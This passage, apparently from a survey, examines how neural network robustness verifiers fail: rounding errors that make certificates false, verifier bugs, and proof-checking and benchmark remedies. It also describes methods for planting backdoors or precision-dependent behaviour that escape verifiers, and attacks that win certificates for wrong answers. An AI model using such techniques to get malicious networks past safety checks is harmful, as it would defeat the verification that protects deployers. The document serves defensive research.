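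With L = 4 and an L-infinity radius of 0.012, the check requires a margin above 0.048. The input (4,000,000, 0.13) passes whether the certifier uses the exact margin or the computed one. But the network gives a different answer for (4,000,000, 0.12), which lies inside the ball, so the certificate is false.

Raising the Lipschitz constant L would not solve the problem, because the output change it allows shrinks towards zero as two inputs approach each other, while rounding errors need not. Between x2 = 0.125 and the next number that single precision can store, the computed m jumps from −0.2 to 0.3. That jump is more than 30 million times the change in the input, and if L were large enough to allow it, almost nothing could be certified.

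### The corrected check

Murray therefore keeps the Lipschitz constant of the exact network and adds a separate bound on the rounding. Let E(x) be the most by which the computed margin at x can differ from the exact one, and let E(ball) be the same limit for every input in the ball. For any x′ in the ball:

1. The computed margin at x′ is at least the exact margin at x′ minus E(ball).
2. The exact margin at x′ is at least the exact margin at x minus L·ε.
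3. The exact margin at x is at least the computed margin at x minus E(x).

Putting these together gives the new condition:

computed margin at x > L·ε + E(x) + E(ball)

The program computes the two error limits layer by layer. The input has no error, because the computer stores it exactly. Each later layer can multiply the error it receives by roughly the norm of its weight matrix, and it adds new rounding error in proportion to the size of the numbers passing through it. The program must also show that no number in the network can become too large for the format to store.

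At (4,000,000, 0.13), each of the two sums can be wrong by up to 0.125, so E(x) and E(ball) are both about 0.25. The corrected check requires a margin above 0.548, so the computed margin of 0.3 fails. At (0.3, 0.25), where the numbers are small, the two limits add up to less than a millionth and make no practical difference.

The corrected check rejected every false certificate that Murray had found and certified nothing on the altered networks at the standard radii. It also rejects some valid certificates on ordinary networks, as the table of certified accuracy shows. HIGGS is a particle-physics dataset, and the two EMNIST datasets contain handwritten characters.

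| Dataset, L2 radius | Check that ignores rounding | Corrected check | Corrected check with measurements |
|---|---|---|---|
| MNIST, 0.3 | 95.40% | 95.17% | 95.31% |
| Fashion MNIST, 0.25 | 79.54% | 78.47% | 79.08% |
| CIFAR-10, 0.141 | 35.95% | 16.96% | 27.52% |
| HIGGS, 0.1 | 62.69% | 59.13% | 61.97% |
| EMNIST ByClass, 0.3 | 75.37% | 74.54% | 75.01% |
| EMNIST Balanced, 0.3 | 71.25% | 68.33% | 70.06% |

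For the last column, the developer also runs the network in double precision on each input before deployment. This shows how large the numbers inside the network are and how much the single-precision results differ from the double-precision ones. The difference is usually much smaller than the worst case.

The correction reduced the share of inputs that could be certified by 27.2 percentage points on CIFAR-10, far more than on the other datasets. The network's hidden layers don't explain this, because the EMNIST ByClass network has the same ones and its share fell by only 1.16 points. The bounds on rounding error grow with the size of the input, while L·ε grows with the radius. A typical CIFAR-10 image has an L2 norm about 200 times the radius, compared with about 35 times for EMNIST ByClass.

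The check takes 2 to 16 milliseconds per input on a laptop, after a one-time calculation per network that takes from a few seconds to about three minutes. Murray compared it with GPUPoly, a verifier based on linear relaxation that also accounts for rounding. GPUPoly's own single-precision mode certified almost nothing on four of five networks. Even when Murray adjusted GPUPoly to count less rounding than actually occurs, it kept between 1.3% and 70% of its certified accuracy on those four networks, while Murray's check kept at least 76.6% on all five. GPUPoly adds a rounding term to every product, and these terms build up from layer to layer.

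Murray checked the mathematics with the proof checker Rocq, but the Python program that applies it has no such proof. The theory covers fully connected networks that round each operation separately, but not yet specialised chips or software that merges several operations into one. At float16, the worst-case error is so large that neither Murray's program nor GPUPoly could certify any input.

### Bounding the ideal network and bounding the deployed one

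Many verifiers account for their own rounding, and their developers describe them as sound for floating-point arithmetic. Szász and colleagues point out that this usually means only that the bounds contain the output the network would produce in exact arithmetic, which they call theoretical soundness. Practical soundness requires the bounds to contain every output the deployed program could produce, whatever order it adds numbers in.

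Outward rounding doesn't guarantee that a verifier's bounds contain the deployed network's output, because the two may add the same numbers in different orders. Suppose a verifier computes 1 + 1 + 2^24 − 2^24 from left to right in single precision. Every step is exact, so interval arithmetic returns an interval containing only 2. A deployed program that computes 2^24 + 1 + 1 − 2^24 loses both ones to rounding and returns 0.

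The interval method covers the deployed result if it uses the same order, precision and rounding rules as the deployed program. If the order is unknown or varies, the verifier needs the order that gives the lowest result. Szász and colleagues proved that sorting the numbers from largest to smallest does not always find this order, and they suspect that finding it is NP-hard in general.

To test existing tools, they made five versions of an MNIST network that behave normally in some computing environments and misclassify almost everything in others. One version classified 98.11% of test images correctly in double precision and 0.11% in single precision. The accuracy of another depended on the order of addition. With the same PyTorch software on a GPU, it was 0.11% when the network processed images one at a time and 98.11% when it processed them in batches of ten.

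They then ran eight verifiers on the first 100 test images. The table shows whether each tool detected the hidden behaviour every time.

| Verifiers | Precision | Order, easy case | Order, harder case | Order, hardest case |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| MIPVerify, MN-BaB, β-CROWN, GCP-CROWN | missed | detected | missed | missed |
| DeepPoly, RefinePoly, DeepZ, RefineZono | missed | detected | detected | missed |

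None of the eight tools was sound for deployment. Szász and colleagues think the four that succeeded in the harder case were lucky, possibly because they compute wider intervals. One objection to the hardest case is that its bad behaviour never appeared in any of the eight environments they tried. They reply that a few orders of addition do trigger it, and that nobody can easily list every order a complex system might use.

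These results also qualify Murray's description of DeepPoly and DeepZ as sound for the network's floating-point execution. That description can hold when the analysis matches the deployed precision and order of operations, but the tests show it does not hold for every deployment.

However, a verifier may not need to find the worst order. Murray's error limits use a classical formula that depends only on how many numbers are added and how large they are, so it holds for any order. For the four numbers above, such a formula allows any result from about −4 to 8, which includes 0. This range is much wider than the range of results that can occur, which is one reason the corrected check loses valid certificates.

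### Following the exact order of operations

A developer who wants tighter bounds can fix the order of operations in the deployed program and make the verifier follow it. The proof then depends on that program, so if a new processor, library version or batch size changes the order, the developer has to verify the network again. The developer may also have to give up fast libraries that choose their own order. Manino and colleagues note that ONNX, a standard file format for exchanging networks, does not record enough detail to determine the order. The developer therefore has to get it from the deployed software.

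Outward rounding can be slow. Tsao and Talbot (2026), in *Towards Continuous Constraint Programming for Sound Neural Network Verification*, ran several tools on nine small networks from the competition's 3-SAT benchmark, with five minutes for each and attacks switched off. The verifier PyRAT, in its CPU mode with outward rounding, settled only one of the nine because it constantly has to switch the processor between rounding up and down. PyRAT's GPU mode cannot control the rounding direction, and it reported two false properties as proved.

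Tsao and Talbot's own tool, JET, performs outward rounding on a GPU. It gave no wrong verdicts but settled only two of the nine networks. Nine cases are too few to rank the tools. JET also models the network in exact arithmetic, so its outward rounding accounts for rounding errors in the verifier's calculation but not in the deployed program's.

### Fixed-point and quantized networks

Another option is to change the network so that the order of addition no longer matters. A quantized network stores its weights and intermediate values as whole numbers multiplied by a fixed scale. Adding whole numbers gives the same result in any order, as long as no running total becomes too large to store.

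Jia and Rinard describe a way to get this benefit even on floating-point hardware. If all activations are multiples of one step size and all weights are multiples of another, every exact sum of their products is a multiple of the two step sizes multiplied together. Suppose that multiple is 0.01 and the hardware's error is never more than 0.004. A computed sum of 0.3537 must come from an exact sum of 0.35, and rounding to the nearest multiple of 0.01 removes the error.

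Quantizing a network makes it coarser and may make it less accurate. The developer also has to verify the quantized network, since a proof about the original does not carry over to the rounded weights. Jia and Rinard noted in 2020 that researchers had studied training and verification much less for quantized networks than for ordinary ones.

Quantized networks can still be verified exactly. *Verification of Bit-Flip Attacks against Quantized Neural Networks* (2025) presents BFAVerifier, a sound and complete method that first tries a quick approximate analysis and, if that fails, solves an equivalent mixed-integer problem. However, its proofs cover attacks that flip bits in the stored weights, not attacks that change the input.

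### Verifying the program itself

The most direct approach is to verify the deployed code. General software verifiers already handle floating-point numbers in C programs such as device drivers. To test whether these verifiers could also handle neural network code, Manino and colleagues wrote 912 test programs, from single functions to whole networks with up to 170,000 parameters. They established the correct verdict for each program in advance, for example by designing the program to have a known verdict or by checking every possible input.

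They ran eight leading software verifiers on these programs. On average, a tool gave the correct verdict on 11% of them, a wrong one on 3% and no usable verdict on the rest. About one in five of the definite verdicts was therefore wrong. The tools could not reliably check more than one layer at a time. Some lacked full models of mathematical functions such as tanh, but supplying the code for those functions hardly improved the results.

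Software verifiers may become more useful. An earlier version of the benchmark led to large improvements in most of the tools between 2023 and 2024, and the current one has been part of the annual software verification competition since the 2026 edition. For now, software verifiers cannot support a safety claim about a complete image classifier. Even the smallest classifier in Murray's experiments had 216,000 parameters, more than the largest network in this benchmark.

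### Proofs about secret weights

Rounding causes a further difficulty when a company wants to prove that its network is robust without revealing the weights. It can use a zero-knowledge proof, a cryptographic method that convinces a customer that a statement is true and discloses nothing else. These proofs work in a finite field, a finite set of whole numbers whose arithmetic wraps around like the hours on a clock, so the company has to represent fractions as scaled whole numbers. This loses more precision than ordinary floating point.

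Zhong, Merbaum and colleagues (2026), in *Certified but Private*, apply this method to CROWN. Their system, PANDA, took five minutes to produce a robustness proof for a network with 2.9 million parameters, and a customer could check the proof in ten seconds. But the paper does not establish that the bounds remain valid after rounding. The cryptography guarantees only that the company carried out the calculation correctly, so if rounding makes a bound too high, the proof will still pass the customer's check.

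Das, Ng and colleagues (2026) found in *Azkaban* that earlier protocols had overlooked this gap. Azkaban computes interval bounds inside the finite field and accounts for the rounding in each operation, including division and the long sums in each layer. It supports fully connected and convolutional networks. On individual fairness, the property that similar people get the same decision, it produced proofs up to 100 times faster than the best earlier protocol. It probably loses some precision, since interval bounds are generally looser than CROWN's. If the company then runs the network in ordinary floating point, the rounding in that program would still need its own bound.

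### Accidents and attacks

The protection a developer needs depends on who can choose the inputs and the weights. If nobody is trying to cause a failure, rounding is a minor risk for single-precision networks. Suppose that inputs to the small network fall at random in the square from −1 to 1 and a complete verifier certifies them at radius 0.05. Only about one input in seven million lies so close to the limit of robustness that an error of 0.0000001 in the distance could make its certificate false. Murray looked for false certificates in ordinary networks at standard radii and found none, which also suggests that the risk is small.

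Lower precision makes accidental false certificates more likely. In float16, Murray found false certificates at radii of up to 0.009, which is 3% of the standard MNIST radius. Many chips run networks in 16-bit or 8-bit formats to save time and energy, so a single-precision result is weak evidence about a network deployed on one of them.

An attacker who controls only the inputs can search for the rare cases where rounding error breaks the guarantee, as Jia and Rinard did, but they need an original input almost exactly at the limit of what the verifier can prove. Requiring the verifier to prove a margin with some slack makes such inputs harder to exploit, but only a proven bound on the rounding error rules them out.

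The risk is greatest when the attacker supplies the weights. Jia and Rinard give the example of an organisation that uses a verifier to decide whether to accept a network from an untrusted source. The supplier can make the rounding errors as large as the attack requires, and neither good test accuracy nor a certificate for exact arithmetic will reveal them. The organisation can start by running the same inputs in single and double precision and comparing the scores. This should expose networks like Murray's, whose errors were about a million times larger than normal. It would miss behaviour that appears only on an untested processor or at an untested batch size, so the organisation also needs a bound that covers the deployed arithmetic.

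## Checking the verifier's own answers

A verifier is a program, so it can contain mistakes. *Generating and Checking DNN Verification Proofs*, by Duong, Nguyen and Dwyer, reports that the leading tools have more than 20,000 lines of code. Most also calculate in floating-point arithmetic to save time, so their bounds can be slightly wrong even when the code is right. This rounding error is separate from rounding in the deployed network.

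Such errors are easy to miss because small ones change a verdict only near a decision boundary. Suppose a programming mistake makes a verifier's lower bound on m too high by 0.03. For the small network at (0.3, 0.25), the true minimum at radius 0.12 is 0.06, so the verdict "proved" is still correct. At radius 0.16, the true minimum is −0.02 but the faulty bound is 0.01, so the verifier wrongly reports "proved". Many verifiers would still answer correctly here because they first run an attack, which would find the counterexample (0.3, 0.09). In those verifiers, the mistake causes a wrong verdict only when the attack misses every counterexample, which is when a user most needs a verifier.

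### Rounding errors inside a complete verifier

In *Fooling a Complete Neural Network Verifier*, Zombori, Bánhelyi and colleagues (2021) added a backdoor to an MNIST classifier that the mixed-integer verifier MIPVerify had already checked. MIPVerify had reported counterexamples for 4.38% of the test images at an L-infinity radius of 0.1. The backdoor shifted the classifier's answer to the next digit whenever the top left pixel was brighter than 0.05. That pixel is black in every MNIST image, and an attacker can brighten it past 0.05 while staying within the radius. Every image therefore had a counterexample or was already misclassified, so the correct figure was 100%, but MIPVerify again reported 4.38%.

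Rounding in MIPVerify's solver had erased the effect of the backdoor. The same thing happened in a simpler test network with all three solvers that Zombori and colleagues tried. MIPVerify's method is complete in exact arithmetic, but that guarantee doesn't hold when the solver rounds.

The proposed defence is to change every weight by a tiny random amount before verifying. The backdoor depends on an exact numerical coincidence, which the random changes destroy. In about half of the altered networks the backdoor stops working, and in the rest it still works but the verifier can detect it. With changes of at most one part in a billion, MIPVerify found counterexamples for 98.3% of the test images when the backdoor still worked. The same changes left the original classifier's accuracy at 98.11% and did not alter the verdict on any image.

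A user can repeat the check with new random changes, or approve and deploy the altered network instead of the original. Zombori and colleagues offer this defence only against their own attack and expect that other numerical attacks are possible.

### Testing verifiers on known answers

Developers often check a verifier by comparing its verdicts with those of other tools. This does not help if only one tool reaches a verdict. In the 2023 competition, Marabou reported every property in a benchmark of vision transformers as proved, and no other tool found a counterexample, but Marabou's results later turned out to be unsound.

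The 2026 results for that benchmark are also hard to check. The tool ACT returned "proved" for all 200 properties, while α,β-CROWN, the next best, proved 123. All of ACT's answers may be correct, but the benchmark's proposers had removed most cases with counterexamples, and they warn that the benchmark may not reveal unsound verifiers.

Zhou, Shen and colleagues (2024), in *SoundnessBench*, therefore built a test with known counterexamples. They trained 26 small networks, each with two classes and between 10 and 75 inputs, to do two things:

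- misclassify a chosen point near the edge of each selected ball, by only a small margin;
- resist PGD attacks everywhere else in the ball.

These aims conflict because resisting a new attack often undid the network's resistance to earlier ones, so the researchers trained each network on attack points from up to 300 recent rounds at once. They then attacked the finished networks with AutoAttack and with PGD, using 1,000 restarts of 5,000 steps each, and kept the 206 planted counterexamples that the attacks missed. In the two networks they examined, these points were on average less than 0.001 from the decision boundary, although the balls had radii of 0.5 and 0.2. The benchmark also includes balls without planted counterexamples so that developers cannot assume every property is false.

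Any "proved" verdict on a ball with a planted counterexample is an error. The table counts these errors.

| Verifier | False proofs | Networks affected |
|---|---|---|
| α,β-CROWN, splitting on neurons | 10 | average pooling |
| α,β-CROWN, splitting the input set | 7 | average pooling |
| NeuralSAT, splitting on neurons | 10 | average pooling |
| NeuralSAT, splitting the input set | 4 | average pooling |
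| Marabou, 2023 version | 29 | tanh, vision transformers |
| Marabou, 2024 version | 0 | none |
| PyRAT | 0 | none |

The errors in α,β-CROWN and NeuralSAT had the same cause. Both tools compute bounds with a library called auto_LiRPA, which mishandled average pooling, a layer that replaces each patch of an image with its average. The library produced wrong bounds, without warning, when the patches overlapped or had gaps between them. A user who compared the two tools could therefore have seen them agree on a false proof. The library's developers fixed the mistake after Zhou and colleagues sent them the test cases. Marabou's developers suspect a problem in how their tool interacts with the commercial solver Gurobi, but nobody has found the exact cause.

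A score of zero errors is limited evidence that a verifier is sound, because a verifier that times out can't give a wrong answer. PyRAT and the 2024 version of Marabou also did not support the vision transformers, on which the older Marabou made 19 of its 29 errors.

SAT ReLU, the competition benchmark built from 3-SAT formulas, also has known answers. Its author generated 50 formulas with a solution and 50 without, so half of the networks have a counterexample. At each counterexample, the output that rejects inputs other than 0 and 1 must be exactly zero, so the counterexamples lie on the boundary of the violating region.

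Ladner and colleagues report that in 2026, α,β-CROWN, NeuralSAT, Bright and Vibecheck answered all 100 questions correctly. PyRAT made no errors but left 11 questions undecided. CORA received one penalty, SuperSimple 14 and Agate 42. Verifiers that passed this test could still be penalized on a newer SoundnessBench with 60 questions, where NeuralSAT received eight penalties and α,β-CROWN one. Vibecheck settled 53 of the 60 without a penalty.

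A developer can also look for mistakes without knowing the right verdict. ACT runs the network on sample inputs and checks that the values inside it stay within the computed bounds. In the small network at radius 0.05, the correct upper bound on h2 is 0.15. If a faulty program gave 0.10, running the network at the corner (0.35, 0.20) would expose the error, even though the property is true. This check can catch large errors with little computation, but sampling may miss small ones.

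### When a counterexample counts

In the competition, a counterexample close to a boundary is hard to validate because the tool and the organizers' software may round differently. Earlier competitions therefore accepted inputs and outputs that missed the specification by no more than a small tolerance.

That tolerance could let two contradictory answers count as correct. For example, the small network is robust at (0.3, 0.11) with a radius of 0.00996, because the lowest x2 in the ball is 0.10004, where m is 0.00008. A verifier can prove this. With a tolerance of 0.0001 on the inputs, another tool could submit (0.3, 0.09994) as a counterexample, since m is −0.00012 there and the answer is B. That input is outside the ball, but the organizers would have accepted it.

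The 2026 rules require the input to satisfy the specification exactly. The organizers run the network on it with a fixed version of the ONNX Runtime software and check the outputs:

- If the outputs also satisfy the specification exactly, the counterexample is correct and any tool that returned "proved" receives a penalty.
- If the outputs miss it by at most 0.0001, the tool still earns full points, but the counterexample cannot be used to penalise a rival's proof.

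The organizers would now reject (0.3, 0.09994). But they would give full points to a tool that submits (0.3, 0.10004), because that point lies in the ball and its m of 0.00008 is within 0.0001 of a violation. A tool that proves the network robust would also earn full points, because under the new rule a doubtful counterexample no longer discredits a valid proof.

Ladner and colleagues acknowledge that the reference software also rounds numbers. For inputs extremely close to the boundary, the classification of a counterexample can depend on how that software runs the network. Using a fixed version makes the competition's decisions repeatable, but they still depend on the implementation.

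### Wrong answers in the 2026 competition

The table lists the tools with at least one penalty in the main track. The penalty column counts both incorrect results and missing counterexamples, so it is not a count of false proofs.

| Tool | Incorrect or missing counterexample | Accepted proofs | Accepted counterexamples |
|---|---|---|---|
| Agate | 955 | 254 | 0 |
| NeuralSAT | 94 | 1,639 | 998 |
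| nnenum | 58 | 683 | 695 |
| SuperSimple | 14 | 544 | 1,007 |
| ACT | 10 | 799 | 759 |
| SobolBox | 2 | 204 | 355 |
| CORA | 1 | 878 | 898 |
| α,β-CROWN | 1 | 1,982 | 1,182 |

Agate's developer blames a last-minute bug in the code that writes out counterexamples. The results fit this explanation, since Agate received 661 penalties on the safeNLP benchmark, where the best tools found 662 counterexamples. It probably found most of the violations but reported them in an invalid form. NeuralSAT (86 of 94) and nnenum (54 of 58) also received most of their penalties on safeNLP, which suggests one repeated fault in each tool.

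A low penalty count is weak evidence that a tool is sound. SobolBox samples the network's outputs and returns "unsat" if its estimated range contains no violation. Its developer describes these verdicts as unsound, yet SobolBox received only two penalties. In most benchmarks, the organizers can detect a false proof only if another tool finds a valid counterexample.

Five tools had no penalties: Vibecheck, PyRAT, NNV, n2v and Bright. Vibecheck finished second overall, and its developers built it in two months with Claude Code, an AI coding tool. Its record is impressive, but a competition cannot rule out errors on networks and layers it did not include.

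### What a proof record contains

A verifier gives a counterexample with a "violated" verdict but usually gives no evidence with a "proved" verdict. A proof-producing verifier supports a "proved" verdict with a proof that no counterexample exists, which a separate, much simpler program can check.

*Neural Network Verification with Proof Production* (2022) describes a proof record for the verifier Marabou. The record is a tree that follows Marabou's case splits, and each branch ends with a list of multipliers that combine the linear constraints into a contradiction. Farkas' lemma guarantees that such multipliers exist whenever a set of linear constraints has no solution.

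The earlier branch-and-bound proof for the small network, at (0.3, 0.25) and radius 0.12, needed only one split. A counterexample would have to satisfy x1 ≥ 0.18, x2 ≥ 0.13 and m ≤ 0. With the multipliers written out, the proof goes like this:

1. Adding the two input limits gives x1 + x2 ≥ 0.31. The first ReLU therefore passes its input through, and h1 = x1 + x2.
2. If x1 ≥ x2, then m = 2·x2 − 0.2. Multiplying x2 ≥ 0.13 by 2 gives m ≥ 0.06, which contradicts m ≤ 0.
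3. If x1 ≤ x2, then m = x1 + x2 − 0.2. Adding x1 ≥ 0.18 and x2 ≥ 0.13, each multiplied by 1, gives m ≥ 0.11, which is again a contradiction.

The record needs only the split, the deduction about the first ReLU and the multipliers, which are 0 and 2 in one case and 1 and 1 in the other. *Proof Minimization in Neural Network Verification* (2025) calls a deduction like the one in step 1 a bound tightening lemma. The checker confirms that the cases cover every possibility, then multiplies and adds. It doesn't have to choose which ReLU to split or search for multipliers. It also needs no division, which makes its arithmetic more stable. If a rounding error led the verifier to a false proof, the check fails at one of the branches and the user gets a warning.

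Proof records can be very long. A counterexample is always short, but a method that produced a short proof for every true property would settle a major open problem by showing that the complexity classes NP and coNP are equal. *Proof Minimization in Neural Network Verification* shortens proofs by removing facts that the contradiction does not use, such as the limit on x1 in step 2. Its best algorithm made proofs 37% to 82% smaller and checking 30% to 88% faster, but added 7% to 20% to the verification time.

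### Checking the checker

The checker can have bugs too. *Neural Network Verification is a Programming Language Challenge* (2025) points out that Marabou's original checker is part of Marabou, is written in C++ and uses floating-point arithmetic. It could therefore make some of the same rounding errors as the verifier.

In *A Certified Proof Checker for Deep Neural Network Verification* (2024), Desmartin, Isac and colleagues rebuilt Marabou's C++ proof checker in Imandra, a programming language that is also a theorem prover. They proved that the checking procedure is sound, so a user no longer has to trust Marabou's search or the C++ checker. The user still has to trust Imandra, which is a general-purpose tool.

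The new checker uses exact arithmetic, which avoids rounding but is slower than floating point. *Towards a Certified Proof Checker for Deep Neural Network Verification* (2023), an earlier account of the project, describes several checking modes that balance reliability against the proof size they can handle in different ways.

Duong and colleagues, whose group also develops NeuralSAT, extend proof checking to branch-and-bound verifiers, the type that now leads the competition. A record of such a proof has to show that the cases cover all combinations of ReLU states and that none contains a counterexample. Checking takes more computation as the number of cases grows. The symmetric ACAS Xu proof in an earlier section, for example, has 168,798 splits and so ends in 168,799 cases. Different processors can check the cases at the same time because none depends on another.

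A checker also needs its own correct description of the network, so it should build the constraints from the original network file. If it had taken the formulas for average pooling from auto_LiRPA, it could have accepted the same false proofs.

The competition doesn't yet require tools to supply proofs for their "unsat" verdicts, but Ladner and colleagues call this requirement a long-term goal.

### Verifying the certifier's code

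Developers can instead prove that the verifying program itself is correct. Tobler and colleagues estimate that this takes about ten times as much effort as writing the program, so it is practical mainly for short programs, such as the Lipschitz check, which compares an input's margin with L·ε.

They had good reason to try. In the program that Leino and colleagues published for this check, they found two bugs and a rounding error:

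- For networks with small weights, a bug made L far too small. For one MNIST network, the program reported a certified accuracy of 98.42% at an L2 radius of 1.58, but attacks found counterexamples for 8,682 of the certified images.
- The program certified any input whose class scores were all equal, whatever the radius. Such an input lies exactly on the decision boundary, so no positive radius is safe.
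- Rounding could reduce L to zero for networks with extremely small weights.

Even without bugs, the published method could make L too small, because it estimates the norm of each weight matrix by a procedure that approaches the true value from below and may be stopped early. Tobler and colleagues use Gram iteration, which approaches the norm from above. For the first layer of the small network, whose L2 norm is √2 (about 1.41), the successive values are 2, 1.68, 1.54 and 1.48. Stopping at any of them gives a valid but looser limit.

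The certifier is written in Dafny, a language in which the programmer states what each piece of code must guarantee and a tool checks the proof that it does. The proof assumes a few standard mathematical facts. On an MNIST network with eight hidden layers, the certifier proved 95.74% of test outputs robust at an L2 radius of 0.3, almost as many as the 95.76% for the unverified program.

Checking an output takes about 8 milliseconds, whatever the size of the network. Computing L beforehand took 20 minutes for a Fashion MNIST network and several hours for a CIFAR-10 network. The larger drawback is that the certifier accepts only fully connected ReLU networks without added constants, and the CIFAR-10 network classified only 57.7% of unaltered images correctly. The proof also covers only an exact version of the network, so Murray could still find false certificates.

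Developers of larger verifiers can start by proving individual components correct. *Proving Termination and Correctness of the Partitioning Engine* (2026) does this for one part of the verifier VeRAPAk.

### What to ask for with a "proved" verdict

The best evidence for a verifier's answer is a proof record that an independent checker has accepted, along with the checker's name and the arithmetic it used. The record should identify the exact network file and specification, so that a reviewer can repeat the check without the verifier.

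If the tool cannot produce a record, the developer should confirm the result with a second verifier that doesn't share its bound library or solver. The developer should also report the version of each tool and its results on SoundnessBench and SAT ReLU. If these tests don't cover one of the network's layer types, the developer can plant counterexamples in a small network that contains it.

It also helps to have the verifier report the proven lower bound on the margin, not just the verdict. A bound of 0.06 would stay positive despite a small numerical error in the verifier, while a bound of 0.0000001 may be entirely due to rounding. A large bound is only weak evidence against programming mistakes, which can cause much larger errors than rounding does.

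If the network comes from an untrusted supplier, the buyer should run the verifier again after making tiny random changes to the weights. If the number of proved inputs changes a lot, the buyer has a reason to reject the network until someone can explain the change.

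## Failures that the proved property leaves out

A system can still do the wrong thing when its proof is correct, with a checked record and a bound on rounding error. This happens when the proved property is not quite the one the system's users need.

### Certificates for wrong answers

A robustness certificate covers only changes up to its radius. A larger change doesn't contradict it, and the altered input can even have a larger certified radius than the original. Suppose the true class of the input (0.3, 0.05) to the small network is B. The network classifies it as B and is robust there up to an L-infinity radius of 0.05. If an attacker raises x2 by 0.2, the input becomes (0.3, 0.25), which the network classifies as A, with robustness up to 0.15. A certificate for the altered input at radius 0.1 is correct because the network classifies every input within that radius as A. The original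 input lies outside that radius, and the calculation doesn't use the true class.

With images, the attacker also has to keep a large change from looking suspicious. *Breaking certified defenses* (Ghiasi, Shafahi and Goldstein, 2020) introduced the Shadow Attack for this purpose. The attack drops PGD's limit on the size of the change and instead penalises three things that people notice: abrupt differences between neighbouring pixels, large shifts in a colour channel, and unequal changes to red, green and blue. The resulting change is mostly a smooth lightening and darkening of the picture. The attack also looks for an image for which all nearby images get the same wrong class, since that produces a large certificate.

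They tested the attack on classifiers that use randomized smoothing, which computes a certified radius from votes on noisy copies of the input. The table gives the average certified L2 radius.

| Dataset | Noise (σ) | Original images | Altered images |
|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10 | 0.12 | 0.14 | 0.22 |
| CIFAR-10 | 0.25 | 0.30 | 0.35 |
| CIFAR-10 | 0.50 | 0.47 | 0.65 |
| CIFAR-10 | 1.00 | 0.78 | 0.85 |
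| ImageNet | 0.25 | 0.30 | 0.31 |
| ImageNet | 0.50 | 0.61 | 0.38 |
| ImageNet | 1.00 | 1.04 | 0.64 |

On CIFAR-10, the wrong answers had larger certificates than the original images at every noise level. On ImageNet, their certificates were smaller than those of the original images at the two higher noise levels, though the attack tried only ten wrong classes per image to save time.

Interval-based certificates had the same weakness. On eight CIFAR-10 networks trained with CROWN-IBP for an L-infinity radius of 8/255, an average of 28.8% of the original images were correctly classified and certified. After the attack, 32.7% of the images were misclassified but certified.

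A large certified radius is therefore not evidence that an image is genuine. It can even help an attacker, because it gives a lower limit on the distance to the nearest adversarial example. *Et Tu Certifications* (2023) describes an attack that uses this information. It found the smallest adversarial change 74% more often than comparable attacks, and its median change was more than 10% smaller.

Ghiasi and colleagues accept that the certificates remain technically correct, but they warn users against treating a certificate as evidence that the predicted class is right.

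### Proofs about rotations, weather and other shifts

Developers can respond by proving robustness to the larger changes they expect. Many of these look small to a person but are very large in the L-infinity norm. Rotating a handwritten digit by 10 degrees shifts points that lie ten pixels from the centre by about 1.7 pixels, so a white pixel at the edge of a stroke can turn black, which is a change of 1, the largest possible.

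Yuan, Wang and Su (2023), in *Precise and Generalized Robustness Certification for Neural Networks*, explain why the set of rotated images is hard to describe. A rotation by angle δ moves the content at position (i, j) to

(i·cos δ − j·sin δ, i·sin δ + j·cos δ)

When software rotates an image, each pixel in the new image usually corresponds to a position between pixels in the original. The software therefore has to interpolate, and each pixel value follows a curve as the angle changes. An early method gave every pixel its own interval, but its proofs often failed because the intervals also allowed many images that were not rotations of the original. The camera-movement benchmark MetaRoom has the same problem. A later method, DeepG, divides the angles into small ranges, estimates linear limits on each pixel value from samples, and widens the limits until they cover every rotation in the range.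 Neither method works for fog or a change of artistic style, because these have no explicit formula.

Yuan and colleagues instead use an image generator, adjusted so that moving its input numbers (the latent code) in one direction gradually changes only one feature, such as the angle or the amount of rain. All the altered versions of an image then correspond to a line segment of codes, which a verifier can handle exactly. For geometric changes, their sets were about 60% tighter than the best earlier ones.

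Wu, Tagomori and colleagues (2022), in *Toward Certified Robustness Against Real-World Distribution Shifts*, measured how much such proofs can cover. They trained generators to imitate each kind of shift, joined each generator to a classifier, and verified the pair as one network. A bound δ limits how far the latent code can move. The table shows how many of 100 correctly classified images they could certify within 20 minutes each.

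| Shift | δ = 0.1 | δ = 0.2 | δ = 0.5 |
|---|---|---|---|
| MNIST, brightness | 99 | 96 | 89 |
| MNIST, scale | 95 | 84 | 3 |
| MNIST, shear | 76 | 4 | 0 |
| MNIST, rotation | 51 | 11 | 1 |
| CIFAR-10, blur | 100 | 99 | 94 |
| CIFAR-10, fog | 84 | 64 | 11 |

The bound δ is not in degrees or any other physical unit, and its effect varies between images. A user has to look at the generated images to see how much rotation a proof covers.

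Training for the expected shift raises the share of images that can be certified. For shear at δ = 0.1, Wu and colleagues certified 62.4% of images on an ordinarily trained network, 73.8% on one trained with PGD and 86.6% on one trained with the generator. The last network lost only 0.7 percentage points of accuracy on unaltered images.

These proofs require the developer to collect examples of every shift, which can mean photographing the same street at different times of day, and to use classifiers smaller than the standard ones. The generator is the hardest problem. Even under favourable conditions, the theory guarantees only that some generated image is probably close to each real one, so the real image may be just outside the proved set. If verification fails, the developer can look at the counterexample and decide whether the classifier or the generator is at fault. A successful proof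 provides no image to inspect, so Wu and colleagues want people to check the generated shifts as well. Neither the proofs nor these checks protect against an attacker who chooses a kind of change that nobody modelled.

### Balls that contain a different digit

Enlarging the ball may bring in inputs that should get a different answer, and a network that is robust throughout the ball must be wrong on those inputs. In *Fundamental Tradeoffs between Invariance and Sensitivity to Adversarial Perturbations*, Tramèr, Behrmann and colleagues (2020) studied these failures, in which the true class changes but the network's answer stays the same. They call them invariance adversarial examples.

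For each of 100 MNIST test images, the researchers' program searched for the most similar training image of a different digit, allowing small rotations and shifts, and altered the test image to resemble it. One researcher also altered 50 images by hand in an image editor. Forty people then labelled a mixture of altered and unaltered digits. An alteration counted as successful if at least 70% of the people who saw the image agreed on a new digit.

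| L-infinity radius | Altered by program | Altered by hand |
|---|---|---|
| 0.3 | 21% | 26% |
| 0.4 | 37% | 88% |

They gave the images altered at radius 0.4 to a network with a certified accuracy of 87% at that radius. It kept the original label on 96% of the program's images, as expected from the proof, but matched the people's labels on only 63% of them. It agreed with the people on 12% of the images altered by hand.

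A radius of 0.4 is too large for MNIST because it lets an attacker fade a white stroke from 1 to 0.6 and brighten a black area from 0 to 0.4. At a radius of 0.5, the ball around every image would contain the same uniformly grey image, so no network could be robust on two images of different digits.

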